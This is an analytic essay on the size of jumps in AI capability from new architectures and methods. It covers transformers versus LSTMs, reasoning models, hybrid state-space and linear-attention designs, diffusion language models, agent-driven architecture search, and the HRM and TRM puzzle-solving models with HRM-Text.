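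Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give it a much larger role. They trained both kinds of network themselves, in a range of sizes up to 29 million weights for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. Both used the same web text, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design. Their measure is the loss, a number that falls as predictions improve. If an LSTM needs computation C to reach some loss and a transformer needs C/f, then the gain is f. It was not constant:

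| Point of comparison | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ operations | 7.9 times |
| Loss that a transformer reaches with about 3×10¹⁶ operations | 29 times |
| Computation typical of 2017 | 77 times |
| Computation typical of 2023, about 10²² operations | 352 times |

The last row is for an early transformer that divides computation between model size and data in the way that was standard before 2022. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could account for, again on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers, and another 16% to the later correction to how developers balance size and data. The other changes they tested, such as new activation functions and optimisers, each improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

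The larger figures are uncertain because the 2023 comparison involves more than ten thousand times as much computation as the biggest training runs in the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference in slope between the two designs by 25% in either direction, their estimate of total progress, originally 3,360-fold, ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also used a plain one-layer LSTM and left out later variants. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers well but hardly any time learning to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The published estimates are also hard to reconcile, since Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho's study for a factor of 60, not 7. It still seems fairly safe to conclude that the gain grows with scale and was already at least several-fold in 2017.

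### Why a scale-dependent gain looks small at first

A transformer's loss falls slightly faster than an LSTM's as computation increases. Part of the loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. Gundlach and colleagues set this part at 1.9 and found that the rest falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for a transformer and C^−0.067 for an LSTM, where C is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation therefore removes about 19% of the avoidable loss for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM.

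To match a transformer that uses computation C, an LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or roughly C^1.39. The gain is the LSTM's computation divided by the transformer's, so it grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

Suppose a small laboratory invents a method with the same advantage in slope over transformers, and the two break even at 10¹⁸ operations. A test at that scale would show no benefit, and at smaller scales the new method would look worse. If the curves stayed straight, the gain would be about 33 times at 10²² operations and about 1,100 times at 10²⁶. An experienced team would train models at several sizes and notice the difference in slope, but a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 is easy to confuse with the effects of tuning.

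This helps explain why the public saw rapid progress over several years rather than one enormous step, even though the transformer's eventual advantage was large. The computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this growth alone would have made modern transformers about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. People who regard AI progress as continuous point out that the best published language-modelling results show at most a change in the rate of improvement around 2017.

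Whether a gain is a step or a slope also affects how many years of progress it represents. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about 2.8 times more efficient each year. At that rate, the factor of 7 equals a little under two years of progress, and the factor of 77 a little over four. The 2023 figure of 352 would equal more than five and a half years, but nobody got that gain in 2017 because models that large were not yet being trained.

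Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with rare changes of architecture accounting for most of it. Small changes can also add up, however. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 21 innovations together cut the time by a factor of 15, though some were faster code, which Gundlach and colleagues wouldn't count as an efficiency gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes more cautiously that the importance of scale-dependent algorithms is weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from the past.

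### The reasoning models of 2024

Reasoning models allow a more direct calculation because the ECI covers the whole period. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, the best model in June 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0. OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 in December. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, that 12.7-point gain would have taken about 19 months. It took six, which put the field about 13 months ahead of the earlier trend.

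The choice of trend changes the result but not its general size. At the 15 points a year that Epoch AI finds after April 2024, the same gain equals ten months of progress, which leaves a lead of only four months. But that rate already includes the reasoning models, so using it understates the jump.

The gain also came in two steps. The smaller o1-mini scored 136.6 in September, more than halfway from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1. Each step was worth nine or ten months at the earlier rate, and they were three months apart. Competitors then caught up quickly. As Epoch AI notes, o1 led the index for a little over three months, compared with about a year for GPT-4. Yet GPT-4 was only about 7 points above GPT-3.5, which came out a year before it, so it was close to the old trend. A long lead can simply mean that rivals are slow. (The score for GPT-3.5 is very uncertain, with an interval from 104 to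 122.)

An April 2026 Epoch AI report found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, fitted the data best. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the line for reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the other in September 2024, and the gap then widens by 8 points a year. After about seven months, this faster growth had added more than the initial jump. The transformer similarly brought a modest immediate gain and a larger one over time.

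The acceleration may be narrower than a single index suggests. The measures that show it mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. Developers also changed several things in the same months, including how much computation models use when answering, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain to one invention.

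### A benchmark can leap while the index stays near its trend

Individual benchmarks often move much faster than this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best score around the benchmark's release in March 2026 was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. Over the same six months, the best ECI score rose from about 158 to 167, or 169 after Epoch AI later changed its method. The 9-point rise to 167 is 2 points more than expected from the trend of 14 points a year, and those 2 points equal less than two months of progress.

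Much of the difference comes from the S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its benchmark score. Opus 4.6 stood at about 155.5 on the index and Astra at 167. For a score to rise from 0.5% to 62.7% over that distance, the curve needs a steepness of about 0.5 per index point. At that steepness, a score rises from 10% to 90% within about 9 points, or less than eight months of ordinary progress.

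The curve predicts about 10% for Claude Opus 5, which scored near 162 on the index in July, but the foundation measured 30%. Developers may have worked specifically on this kind of task, or Opus 5 may have had a relevant skill that the index doesn't capture.

The test conditions can matter more than the model. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, the foundation also tested it with software that used OpenAI's features for managing long contexts, and it scored 99.9%. Comparing that figure with the 0.5% from March would mean counting a change of software as progress in AI.

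ARC-AGI-3 is a narrow measure, more like the height of a tower than how well a product does its whole job. Developers and reporters also follow dozens of benchmarks, so a jump on at least one of them is very likely in a given year. A jump on one benchmark is good evidence of a new ability, but only weak evidence that a laboratory is a year ahead overall.

### The size of jump to expect

On these figures, a successful new AI method has been worth roughly one to four years of progress at the rate of its time. Reasoning models are near the bottom of that range, and the transformer is at two to four years, depending on the study. At the current rate of 14 ECI points a year, an advance as large as the first reasoning models would put a new system about 14 or 15 points above the trend. That gap would be obvious to anyone who could test the system, though competitors might still close it within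 months.

The range applies only to methods that succeeded. Many proposed replacements for LSTMs and transformers never reached the frontier and brought no jump. The expected gain from an unproven architecture is therefore well below one year, even if its designers are competent and honest.

The record is too short to rule out a much larger jump. AlexNet, the transformer and reasoning models each produced a jump of less than ten years of progress. But even if 63% of major new methods produced jumps of ten years or more, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing three smaller ones in a row (0.37³ is about 0.05). The wider history of technology makes a rate that high implausible, but does not establish the true rate. Nuclear weapons show that a new physical principle can break a very long trend.

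The next jump could also be sharper than the last ones, because leading laboratories now have the chips to train at much larger scale. In 2017 no company was training models at the scale where the transformer's advantage was greatest, so the gain came gradually as training budgets grew. A leading laboratory that found a similarly scale-dependent method today could get most of the gain in its first full-sized training run.

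## Cheaper ways to process text: experiments and products

Most proposed replacements for the transformer aim to do the same job with less computation. They replace some or all of its attention layers with a calculation that grows more slowly with the length of the text. Researchers have compared several of these designs with transformers of the same size trained on the same data, so the evidence about them is better than the evidence about most other possible successors.

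### Why attention is expensive

The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the text's length. A short novel of 100,000 tokens requires 5 billion comparisons in each layer of the network.

The other problem is memory. While a transformer writes, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Suppose a model with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, and each layer stores 1,024 numbers for a token's keys and 1,024 for its values, at two bytes each. One token takes up 2 × 1,024 × 32 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. A text of 100,000 tokens fills 13 gigabytes, almost as much as the 16 gigabytes of weights. A million tokens fill 131 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia H100 chip. Every user's conversation needs its own keys and values, and the chip has to read all of them for each token it writes.

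For short texts, attention is only a small part of the computation. If four queries share each key in this model, attention takes about half a million operations per new token for every earlier token (4 × 4,096 × 32). The rest of the network takes about 16 billion operations per new token, however long the text is. Attention therefore takes more computation than the rest only after about 30,000 tokens.

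In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a small transformer, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, against their own attention-free design of the same name. When they increased the length from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the total time for reading and writing rose 17-fold for the transformer and fourfold for Mamba-3. At the longer length, the transformer took about seven times as long as Mamba-3. Almost all of that difference came from writing, and the transformer was still about a quarter faster at reading the prompt.

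### State-space models

Mamba-3 is a state-space model. Like an LSTM, it carries a state of fixed size through the text and updates it at each token. The simplest version of the recurrence, from its predecessor Mamba-2, is

h(t) = α(t)·h(t−1) + γ(t)·B(t)·x(t)

y(t) = C(t)·h(t)

where x(t) is the input from the current token, h(t) is the state and y(t) is the output. B(t) sets where in the state the new input goes, and C(t) sets which parts of the state the output draws on. The number α(t), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state survives. If α is 0.99 at every step, a token's contribution shrinks to 37% after 100 tokens and to 0.004% after 1,000. The network computes these values from the current token, so it can learn to keep nearly everything when it meets a filler word and to clear the state when a new topic begins.

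The update only multiplies the old state and adds something to it, so a token's share of any later state is its original contribution times all the α values in between. A chip can compute many of these products at once, so training doesn't have to go token by token the way it does for an LSTM.

The simpler update also makes the model less capable at some tasks. A one-layer LSTM can work out whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, but Mamba-2 does no better than guessing because its state can only shrink, not flip back and forth. Mamba-3, which also lets the state rotate, solves the task perfectly. The state can make half a turn for each 1, so it returns to where it started after an even number of ones. This is a gain in capability, though transformers already handle many practical tasks that involve some counting or tracking.

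### Linear attention and the delta rule

Another way to get a state of fixed size is to start from attention and leave out the softmax. The output for token i is then the sum of (q(i)·k(j))·v(j) over all earlier tokens j. Because q(i) is the same in every term, the network can add up the rest in advance. It keeps a table of numbers, S, and updates it by

S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t)·k(t)ᵀ

so that the output is just S(t)·q(t). The table stays the same size however many tokens go into it.

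Plain addition causes trouble when information changes. Suppose that a text gives the price of tea as 4 and later as 7. Both values go into the table under the same key, and a query for the price of tea returns 11. The delta rule first looks up what the table holds for the key and then adds only the difference:

S(t) = S(t−1) + β(t)·(v(t) − S(t−1)·k(t))·k(t)ᵀ

With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the table holds 4, the correction is 3 and the query returns 7. DeltaNet uses this rule, and Gated DeltaNet adds a fading factor like Mamba's α. Lahoti and colleagues explain that Mamba-2 is linear attention with fading, where C serves as the query, B as the key and x as the value.

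Storing a table of 128 by 128 numbers for each of 32 heads (attention calculations that run side by side) in each of 32 layers takes 34 megabytes, as much as the transformer in the earlier example needs for the keys and values of 256 tokens. For a text of 100,000 tokens, this takes 400 times less memory than the transformer needs, but the network has to fit everything it will need later into those 34 megabytes.

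### What fixed-state models lose and a few attention layers restore

Lahoti and colleagues trained transformers, Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 at four sizes from 180 million to 1.5 billion weights, each on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. At the largest size, the designs without attention scored slightly higher on common tests of language and reasoning. The transformer averaged 55.4%, Gated DeltaNet 55.8% and Mamba-3 56.4%.

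Another variant of Mamba-3 reached 57.6%. It does up to four times as much arithmetic per token as Mamba-2 but generates text at a similar speed, because the extra arithmetic uses chip capacity that would otherwise be mostly idle. When generating text, Mamba performs about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves from memory, whereas an H100 can perform about 295 in the time it takes to move a byte.

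Tests of exact recall gave a different result. In these, the model reads a passage of up to about 2,000 tokens and has to reproduce a detail from it:

| Model with 1.5 billion weights | Web pages (SWDE) | Official documents (FDA) | Encyclopedia passages (SQuAD) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 46.6 | 67.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 32.7 | 28.3 | 40.0 | 63.5 |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 40.1 | 64.5 |
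| Gated DeltaNet with one attention layer in six | 54.6 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 64.5 |
| Mamba-3 with one attention layer in six | 58.5 | 65.9 | 47.0 | 64.8 |

The fixed-state models do nearly as well as transformers on trivia, where the model may have learned the answer in training, but far worse on documents full of names and numbers. A fixed-state model reads the document before the question, so its state may not retain the detail it needs, while a transformer can look back at the document.

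One attention layer in six was enough to close most of the gap, and the Mamba-3 hybrid beat the transformer on web pages and official documents. The details of the design still matter a lot, and Lahoti and colleagues describe the behaviour of hybrids as "oftentimes unintuitive". When they added a normalisation step, which keeps numbers in a suitable range, the hybrid's score on official documents fell from 65.9 to 52.4, but its score on a test of finding one item in a text twice as long as any in training rose from 8.8 to 56.8.

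*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest close comparison. Its hybrid has 7 billion weights, uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid needed 49% fewer training tokens than the transformer Olmo 3 to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On RULER, a test of using long texts, it scored 14.1% higher than Olmo 3 at 64,000 tokens. Ai2, the non-profit institute that released both models, closely matched their data, training recipe and method of splitting text into tokens.

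Olmo 3 combines full attention layers with windowed ones, in which each token can draw only on recent tokens. The researchers replaced the windowed layers. The experiment therefore shows that recurrent layers beat windowed attention in a model that also has full attention layers, but not that either could work without them.

Merrill and colleagues also prove that hybrids can express tasks that neither transformers nor purely recurrent networks can. Such a task might involve following a long series of swaps and then looking up an exact item in the text. The proof shows what a hybrid could compute, but training may not find the right weights. The Olmo Hybrid results are better evidence for now, because they come from a model trained at a useful size.

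Hybrid models still have some of attention's memory and computing demands. If one layer in four uses full attention, the 13 gigabytes in the earlier example shrink to a little over 3, but they still grow with every token. The number of comparisons also falls to a quarter, but it still quadruples when the text doubles in length. A hybrid that handles a million tokens comfortably would again need too much memory and computation at four million.

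### Hybrids in products

Hybrids are already common among open-weight models. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4. Lahoti and colleagues write that large hybrids from several of these companies match pure transformers and are much more efficient. Kimi Linear was a smaller release than Moonshot's main K2 models, which suggests that the company was still testing the design. But the Chinese developer MiniMax returned to full attention after using linear attention in earlier models.

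Networks without attention are used where memory and power are scarce. According to Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, RWKV's developers shipped their recurrent design to 1.5 billion Windows computers in 2024 for use by Microsoft's Copilot. Hardly anyone noticed, although this must be one of the widest releases of any alternative to the transformer by number of machines.

### Automated searches for better designs

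This field suits automation because it has many similar designs with small differences between them. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which LLM agents look for improvements to linear attention. One agent proposes a change and writes the code, another trains the network and fixes errors, and a third analyses the result for the next round.

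The system ran 1,773 experiments on tiny networks with 20 million weights, and 1,350 of them passed its filters by doing better than DeltaNet. The researchers retrained about 150 of these with 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. Averaged over 14 tests, the best of the five beat DeltaNet by 0.97 percentage points, while Mamba-2, which was designed by people, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points.

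Xu and colleagues present this as nearly three times the gain of Mamba-2, which is correct but makes two small differences sound large. The best design gained 1.52 points on the eight tests that had guided the search and 0.25 on the six new ones. Scores on one of the new tests move in steps of 0.83 points, which corresponds to one question in 120. Gated DeltaNet got six fewer questions right than DeltaNet on that test, which alone lowered its average by 0.36 points, slightly more than Mamba-2's whole advantage. Gated DeltaNet finished below DeltaNet overall in this experiment, although its designers intended it as an improvement.

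The first version of the paper was titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) still cites it under that title. AlphaGo beat the best human players, but the ASI-Arch designs beat a small recurrent network, and the published comparison doesn't include a transformer. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes the same 105 designs more soberly, as having "surpassed the DeltaNet baseline".

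Experiments at this scale can show that a design trains stably and that it beats similar designs under equal conditions. They also weed out bad ideas with little compute. But training 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens takes about 1.2×10²⁰ operations, and GPT-4 took more than 100,000 times as many. The transformer's own advantage changed greatly with scale, so a one-point lead at this size is weak evidence for or against an advantage at the frontier.

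A later experiment addresses several of these weaknesses. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used 16 agents based on GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a background in a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes on its earlier attempts. The team of agents had 80 rounds to beat Gated DeltaNet-2, a stronger baseline than DeltaNet. Designs that needed more computation per token got fewer training tokens, so that none could win just by using more computation.

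The winning design adds a single running vector to Gated DeltaNet-2's table. The vector gives every query the same summary of the context, whereas the table's output depends on the query. The agents found the design using models with 150 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights and roughly 100 billion training tokens, it beat the baseline in every category that Liu and colleagues tested. Searches without the different backgrounds stalled early, and searches that aimed only at better next-token prediction found improvements that carried over less reliably to other tests. Agents can evidently do useful work on architectures, but so far they have found only refinements within a known family.

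### Diffusion language models

Diffusion models instead change how text is generated. An ordinary LLM writes one token at a time, so a 500-token answer takes 500 consecutive passes through the network. A diffusion language model starts with a noisy or incomplete version of the whole answer, or of a long block, and improves many positions in each pass. If it needs 50 passes, it takes a tenth as many consecutive steps. Each pass requires more calculation, but chips have spare computing capacity while a model is generating text.

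Tokens generated in the same pass may not fit together. If a sentence could end in "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model that fills in both words at once may produce "New Angeles". The model therefore has to keep its most probable tokens and predict the others again. More passes improve the text but reduce the gain in speed. A diffusion model can still use a transformer, since diffusion changes the order in which tokens appear but not necessarily the layers that produce them.

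Inception, the main company selling such models, released Mercury 3 in October 2026. iXBT Live's *Inception представила Mercury 3* reports the company's figure of 1,068 tokens a second on Nvidia chips, a context window of a million tokens, and a size more than 40 times that of the first Mercury. TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce* reports Inception's claim that the model is four to eight times as fast as GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, and better than all three at tasks for AI agents. At those speeds, Mercury 3 would write a 1,000-token answer in about one second, and the others would take roughly four to seven and a half seconds.

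All three rivals are small models built for speed and low prices. Even if every claim holds up, Mercury 3 is much faster than other models in its class but well short of the frontier in ability. The launch figures come from Inception, and DonanımHaber reported in its launch coverage that independent tests were still to come.

A little outside evidence is available on earlier versions. *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, from The Decoder, reports the company's own figure of 1,009 tokens a second for Mercury 2, which was released in February 2026. LabIndex's directory entry, *Mercury (Diffusion LLM)*, lists about 929 next to a score from Artificial Analysis. If the speed also comes from Artificial Analysis, Inception overstated it by less than a tenth. This makes the claim of about 1,000 tokens a second for Mercury 3 quite believable, but it isn't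 evidence for the claims about quality.

Raw speed also differs from the time a user waits. Inception says an earlier Mercury model cut processing in one customer's setup from about 150 seconds to 27. IlSoftware.it's *Il modello AI Mercury 2.5 oltre ogni limite* points out that this is the seller's own result from one configuration, and that a fair comparison would need the same hardware, prompts and measures.

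Nobody outside Inception can tell how much of Mercury's performance comes from diffusion. When the first Mercury model appeared, *Text Generation by Diffusion* noted that the company had not disclosed the model's size, training data or training methods. A matched pair like Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would settle the question, but none is public for Mercury.

### The Rush–Frankle wager

Jonathan Frankle, the chief AI scientist at Databricks, and Sasha Rush, a computer scientist known for his work on language models, have a public bet on whether any alternative will overtake the transformer. Frankle is betting on the transformer. Under the terms in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, he wins if a transformer or a close relative still has the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

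Frankle's reasons are mostly historical. In an interview that TubeGraph summarises, he says it took about a generation to get from the LSTM to the transformer, and that newcomers tend to think the next big thing will arrive soon. He also concedes that LSTMs might have gone much further if people had put the same effort into scaling them.

With weeks to go, Frankle is very likely to win, since no system without attention is close to the lead. Manifold, where people trade with play money, put the chance at 64% in April 2026. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98% in November 2025, with only 19 forecasters. The Manifold figure seems much too low, unless traders were worried about how the judges would interpret the terms.

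That worry has some basis. One participant on Manifold reported that Rush said a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, still counts as long as the experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids and got no clear ruling. If a hybrid led on 1 January with three quarters of its attention layers replaced, both men could claim to be partly right. The leading companies also publish little about the architecture of their best models, so outsiders might not know that a hybrid was in the lead.

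### How lower cost turns into capability

The large gains from these designs so far have been in speed, memory and training data. Mamba-3's success at counting ones is an exception, and *Olmo Hybrid* argues that recurrent layers make models more expressive and better at scaling, as well as saving memory. But the measured gains over transformers on general tests are a point or two.

More efficient training can still lead to a more capable model. Ai2 (2026) explains in its newsletter that a developer can either match an earlier model with half the data or use the same data to train a better one. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a factor of two equals about eight months of algorithmic progress. The factor of two is based on one benchmark and a training run that used about an eightieth of GPT-4's computation, so the advantage at the frontier may be larger or smaller.

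Generating text with less compute also helps reasoning models, which do better when they can think longer or try again. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 10% of attempts and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. If a new design makes seven attempts in the time that one used to take, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. The real gain would be smaller, because a model that misunderstands a problem often does so every time. Where no automatic test exists, the extra attempts help much less, because somebody still has to pick out the right one.

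Efficiency gains of this size are unlikely to put a small laboratory ahead. A company with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need a hundredfold gain just to catch up, and Olmo Hybrid's is twofold. The leader can also adopt the same layers, as developers of open models have already done with Gated DeltaNet. To surprise anyone with its capabilities and not just its low price, a secret design would have to be far more efficient than anything in the published comparisons, or keep improving with scale long after the others stop.

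## Systems meant to learn or reason differently from LLMs

Hybrid and diffusion models do the same work as LLMs more efficiently. Several other lines of research try to change how a system reasons, what it learns from, or when it learns, so any of them could become a new paradigm. Their results are also more startling, because a tiny network sometimes beats LLMs thousands of times its size on a particular test. The best-documented example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which in 2025 led one observer to predict a rival to GPT-4 within six months.

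### How HRM reasons without words

Whereas a reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps and reads them back, HRM keeps its working in lists of numbers and revises them many times before it gives an answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe two small networks, a fast one (L) for details and a slow one (H) for the overall plan. Each has its own state, z, and x stands for the puzzle:

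z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

The L network runs twice, then the H network runs once, and this cycle repeats once to complete a pass. Each network has four layers, so one pass amounts to 24 layers of computation. The model can make up to 16 passes, or 384 layers, although it stores the weights of only eight. During training, the program checks the answer after every pass, adjusts the weights, and starts the next pass from where the last one stopped.

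HRM has 27 million weights. Wang and colleagues, most at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, trained it from scratch on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle, with no text. It solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 74.5% of a set of large mazes. The LLMs they tested scored zero on both. On ARC-AGI-1, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid, HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7.

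The comparison in size is less impressive than it looks. Specialised networks have long been small (AlphaZero has roughly as many weights as HRM), and most of an LLM's weights hold knowledge that doesn't help solve a Sudoku. An LLM that can run code could also write an ordinary Sudoku solver, which would get every puzzle right.

### Where the ARC score came from

The ARC Prize Foundation tested HRM on 100 hidden tasks and then examined the system's components. The foundation's write-up, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports a score of 32% on those tasks, which is lower than the published figure but still high for so small a model. HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

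The more important test replaced the two-part network with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. ARC Prize found that repeatedly refining the answer mattered far more than the architecture, especially during training. Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. The brain-inspired architecture had looked decisive in the original paper because a 27-million-weight baseline that predicted the answer directly scored only 21%. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that an eight-layer version with only the fast network did about as well as the original HRM.

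HRM had also been trained on the worked examples that come with each puzzle in its test. This was fair, since the training data didn't include the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on only the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31%. So HRM had learned little that carried over from one puzzle to another. It identified each puzzle by a code and couldn't be run on a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training data.

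The figure of "1,000 examples" also understates the training data. The researchers created up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating it, flipping it or swapping colours, so the network trained on hundreds of thousands of grids. ARC Prize found that 300 variants per puzzle worked nearly as well, and that 30 came within 4% of the best result.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, showed that an even simpler design could outperform HRM. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer one. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps the puzzle, its current answer and a list of working notes. It updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats. With 7 million weights, it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

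Much of TRM's gain came from its training method. HRM's training adjusts the weights using only the last two steps of a pass. TRM's training uses a full cycle of updates, which raised its Sudoku score from 56.5% to 87.4%.

But TRM is a poor guide to larger systems. Doubling the number of layers to four lowered the Sudoku score to 79.5%, with fewer repetitions to keep the computation about the same. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that bigger networks memorised the few training puzzles. The version without attention did best on Sudoku but solved none of the mazes, while the version with attention solved 85.3% of them. The best design therefore depended on the puzzle, whereas a general model would have to handle every task with one design. TRM also gives a single fixed answer to each input, whereas most questions in language have many good answers.

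Like HRM, TRM learns a separate code for every ARC puzzle and votes among its answers to 1,000 variants of it. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined the released model because it was unclear how much of the score came from the architecture and how much from these two methods.

*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026), a later paper on recursive puzzle solvers, still uses the maze and ARC puzzles. It compares its results with DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were well over a year and a half old by then. A recursive network that beats those two models may be far behind current LLMs.

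### A prediction of a GPT-4 rival by February 2026

In July 2025, before ARC Prize published its analysis, a forum post argued that safety researchers were concentrating too much on LLMs. The post gave about a 75% chance that HRM or related research would produce a language model as good as GPT-4 by 1 February 2026. The model would have to be at least ten times smaller than GPT-4 and could not be an adapted or distilled transformer. The post also predicted that it would come from a small laboratory such as Sapient and keep learning as people used it.

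The author's main reason was efficiency. If HRM could match an LLM with thousands of times as many weights, it could lose most of that advantage as it was scaled up and still change the field. Like Byrnes, the author pointed to the human brain as proof that much more efficient learning is possible.

Commenters were much more doubtful. One put the chance at 10%, and another gave about 1% to the broader claim that a new architecture would surpass transformers within two years. They pointed out that HRM had done nothing with language, mathematics or programming, and that most promising designs don't scale. One who had read the code noticed that HRM was trained on examples from the evaluation puzzles. A prediction market on an HRM-based version of the claim stood at 12%, and Manifold's *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* stood at 9% in October 2025.

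After ARC Prize's analysis and the release of GPT-5, which did well on tests of independent work, the author came to see both a very rapid rise and the specific predictions as less likely. The author still thought the wider line of research was worth worrying about.

February came without such a model. Sapient released its first HRM language model, HRM-Text, on 18 May 2026, three and a half months after the deadline. Even with an extension, it would have failed Manifold's main test, which required a model to beat GPT-4 on at least half of the benchmarks they had in common. The figures for GPT-4 are the ones that OpenAI published in 2023:

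| Test | GPT-4 | HRM-Text |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 60.7 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 96.3 | 81.9 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 95.3 | 63.4 |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 87.5 | 72.4 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.0 | 84.5 |

HRM-Text wins one of the six. Its results are still strong for a model with a billion weights, and better than many sceptics would have guessed in July 2025.

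The 75% estimate was too high even on the evidence of the time. For it to come true, the method had to be adapted to language, its efficiency had to hold at a much larger scale, the model had to match GPT-4 across many subjects, and all this had to happen within six months. To get 75% overall, each of these four conditions needs a probability of about 93%, given the ones before it. If each has a probability of 55%, which is still generous for an untested architecture, the total is about 9%, the same as the market's figure.

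### What HRM-Text adds

Training HRM-Text took 46 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $1,500. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model performs about as well as open models with 2 to 7 billion weights while using 96 to 432 times less training computation. Sapient Intelligence's launch announcement (2026) described the model as going "beyond standard transformer design", although each of its two modules is a 16-layer transformer.

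The paper includes the kind of comparison that was missing in 2025. Wang and colleagues trained HRM and a standard transformer with the same amount of computation and changed the training method one step at a time. These are the scores on MMLU:

| Training method | Transformer | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Predict every token, question and answer alike | 40.6 | 43.7 |
| Predict only the answer | 47.7 | 50.6 |
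| Predict only the answer, and let each token of the question draw on later ones too | 53.2 | 60.7 |

The new training method adds 12.6 points to the transformer's score. Replacing the transformer with HRM adds another 7.6 points under that method, but only about 3 under either of the simpler methods. The architecture helps, and it seems to help most with the new training method.

Most of the headline saving of up to 432 times less computation therefore doesn't depend on HRM. The plain transformer, with the best training method and the same small amount of computation, scored 53.2%, less than five points below Llama 3.2 3B, which used about 160 times as much. Much of the saving comes from training only on questions and answers, many of them similar in form to the tests, instead of on general web text. Larger LLMs also wrote some of that material, and the comparison leaves out the computation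 this took. Training on such a narrow range of material also limits what the model knows, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that factual knowledge still depends more on a model's size and the range of its data.

TRM beat HRM on Sudokus and mazes but not on language, so choosing which design to scale up from the puzzle results would have meant choosing the wrong one. With a billion weights, TRM trained unstably and scored 67.6% on GSM8K, against HRM's 84.5%. At 0.6 billion weights the two scored about the same, but TRM needed twice the computation.

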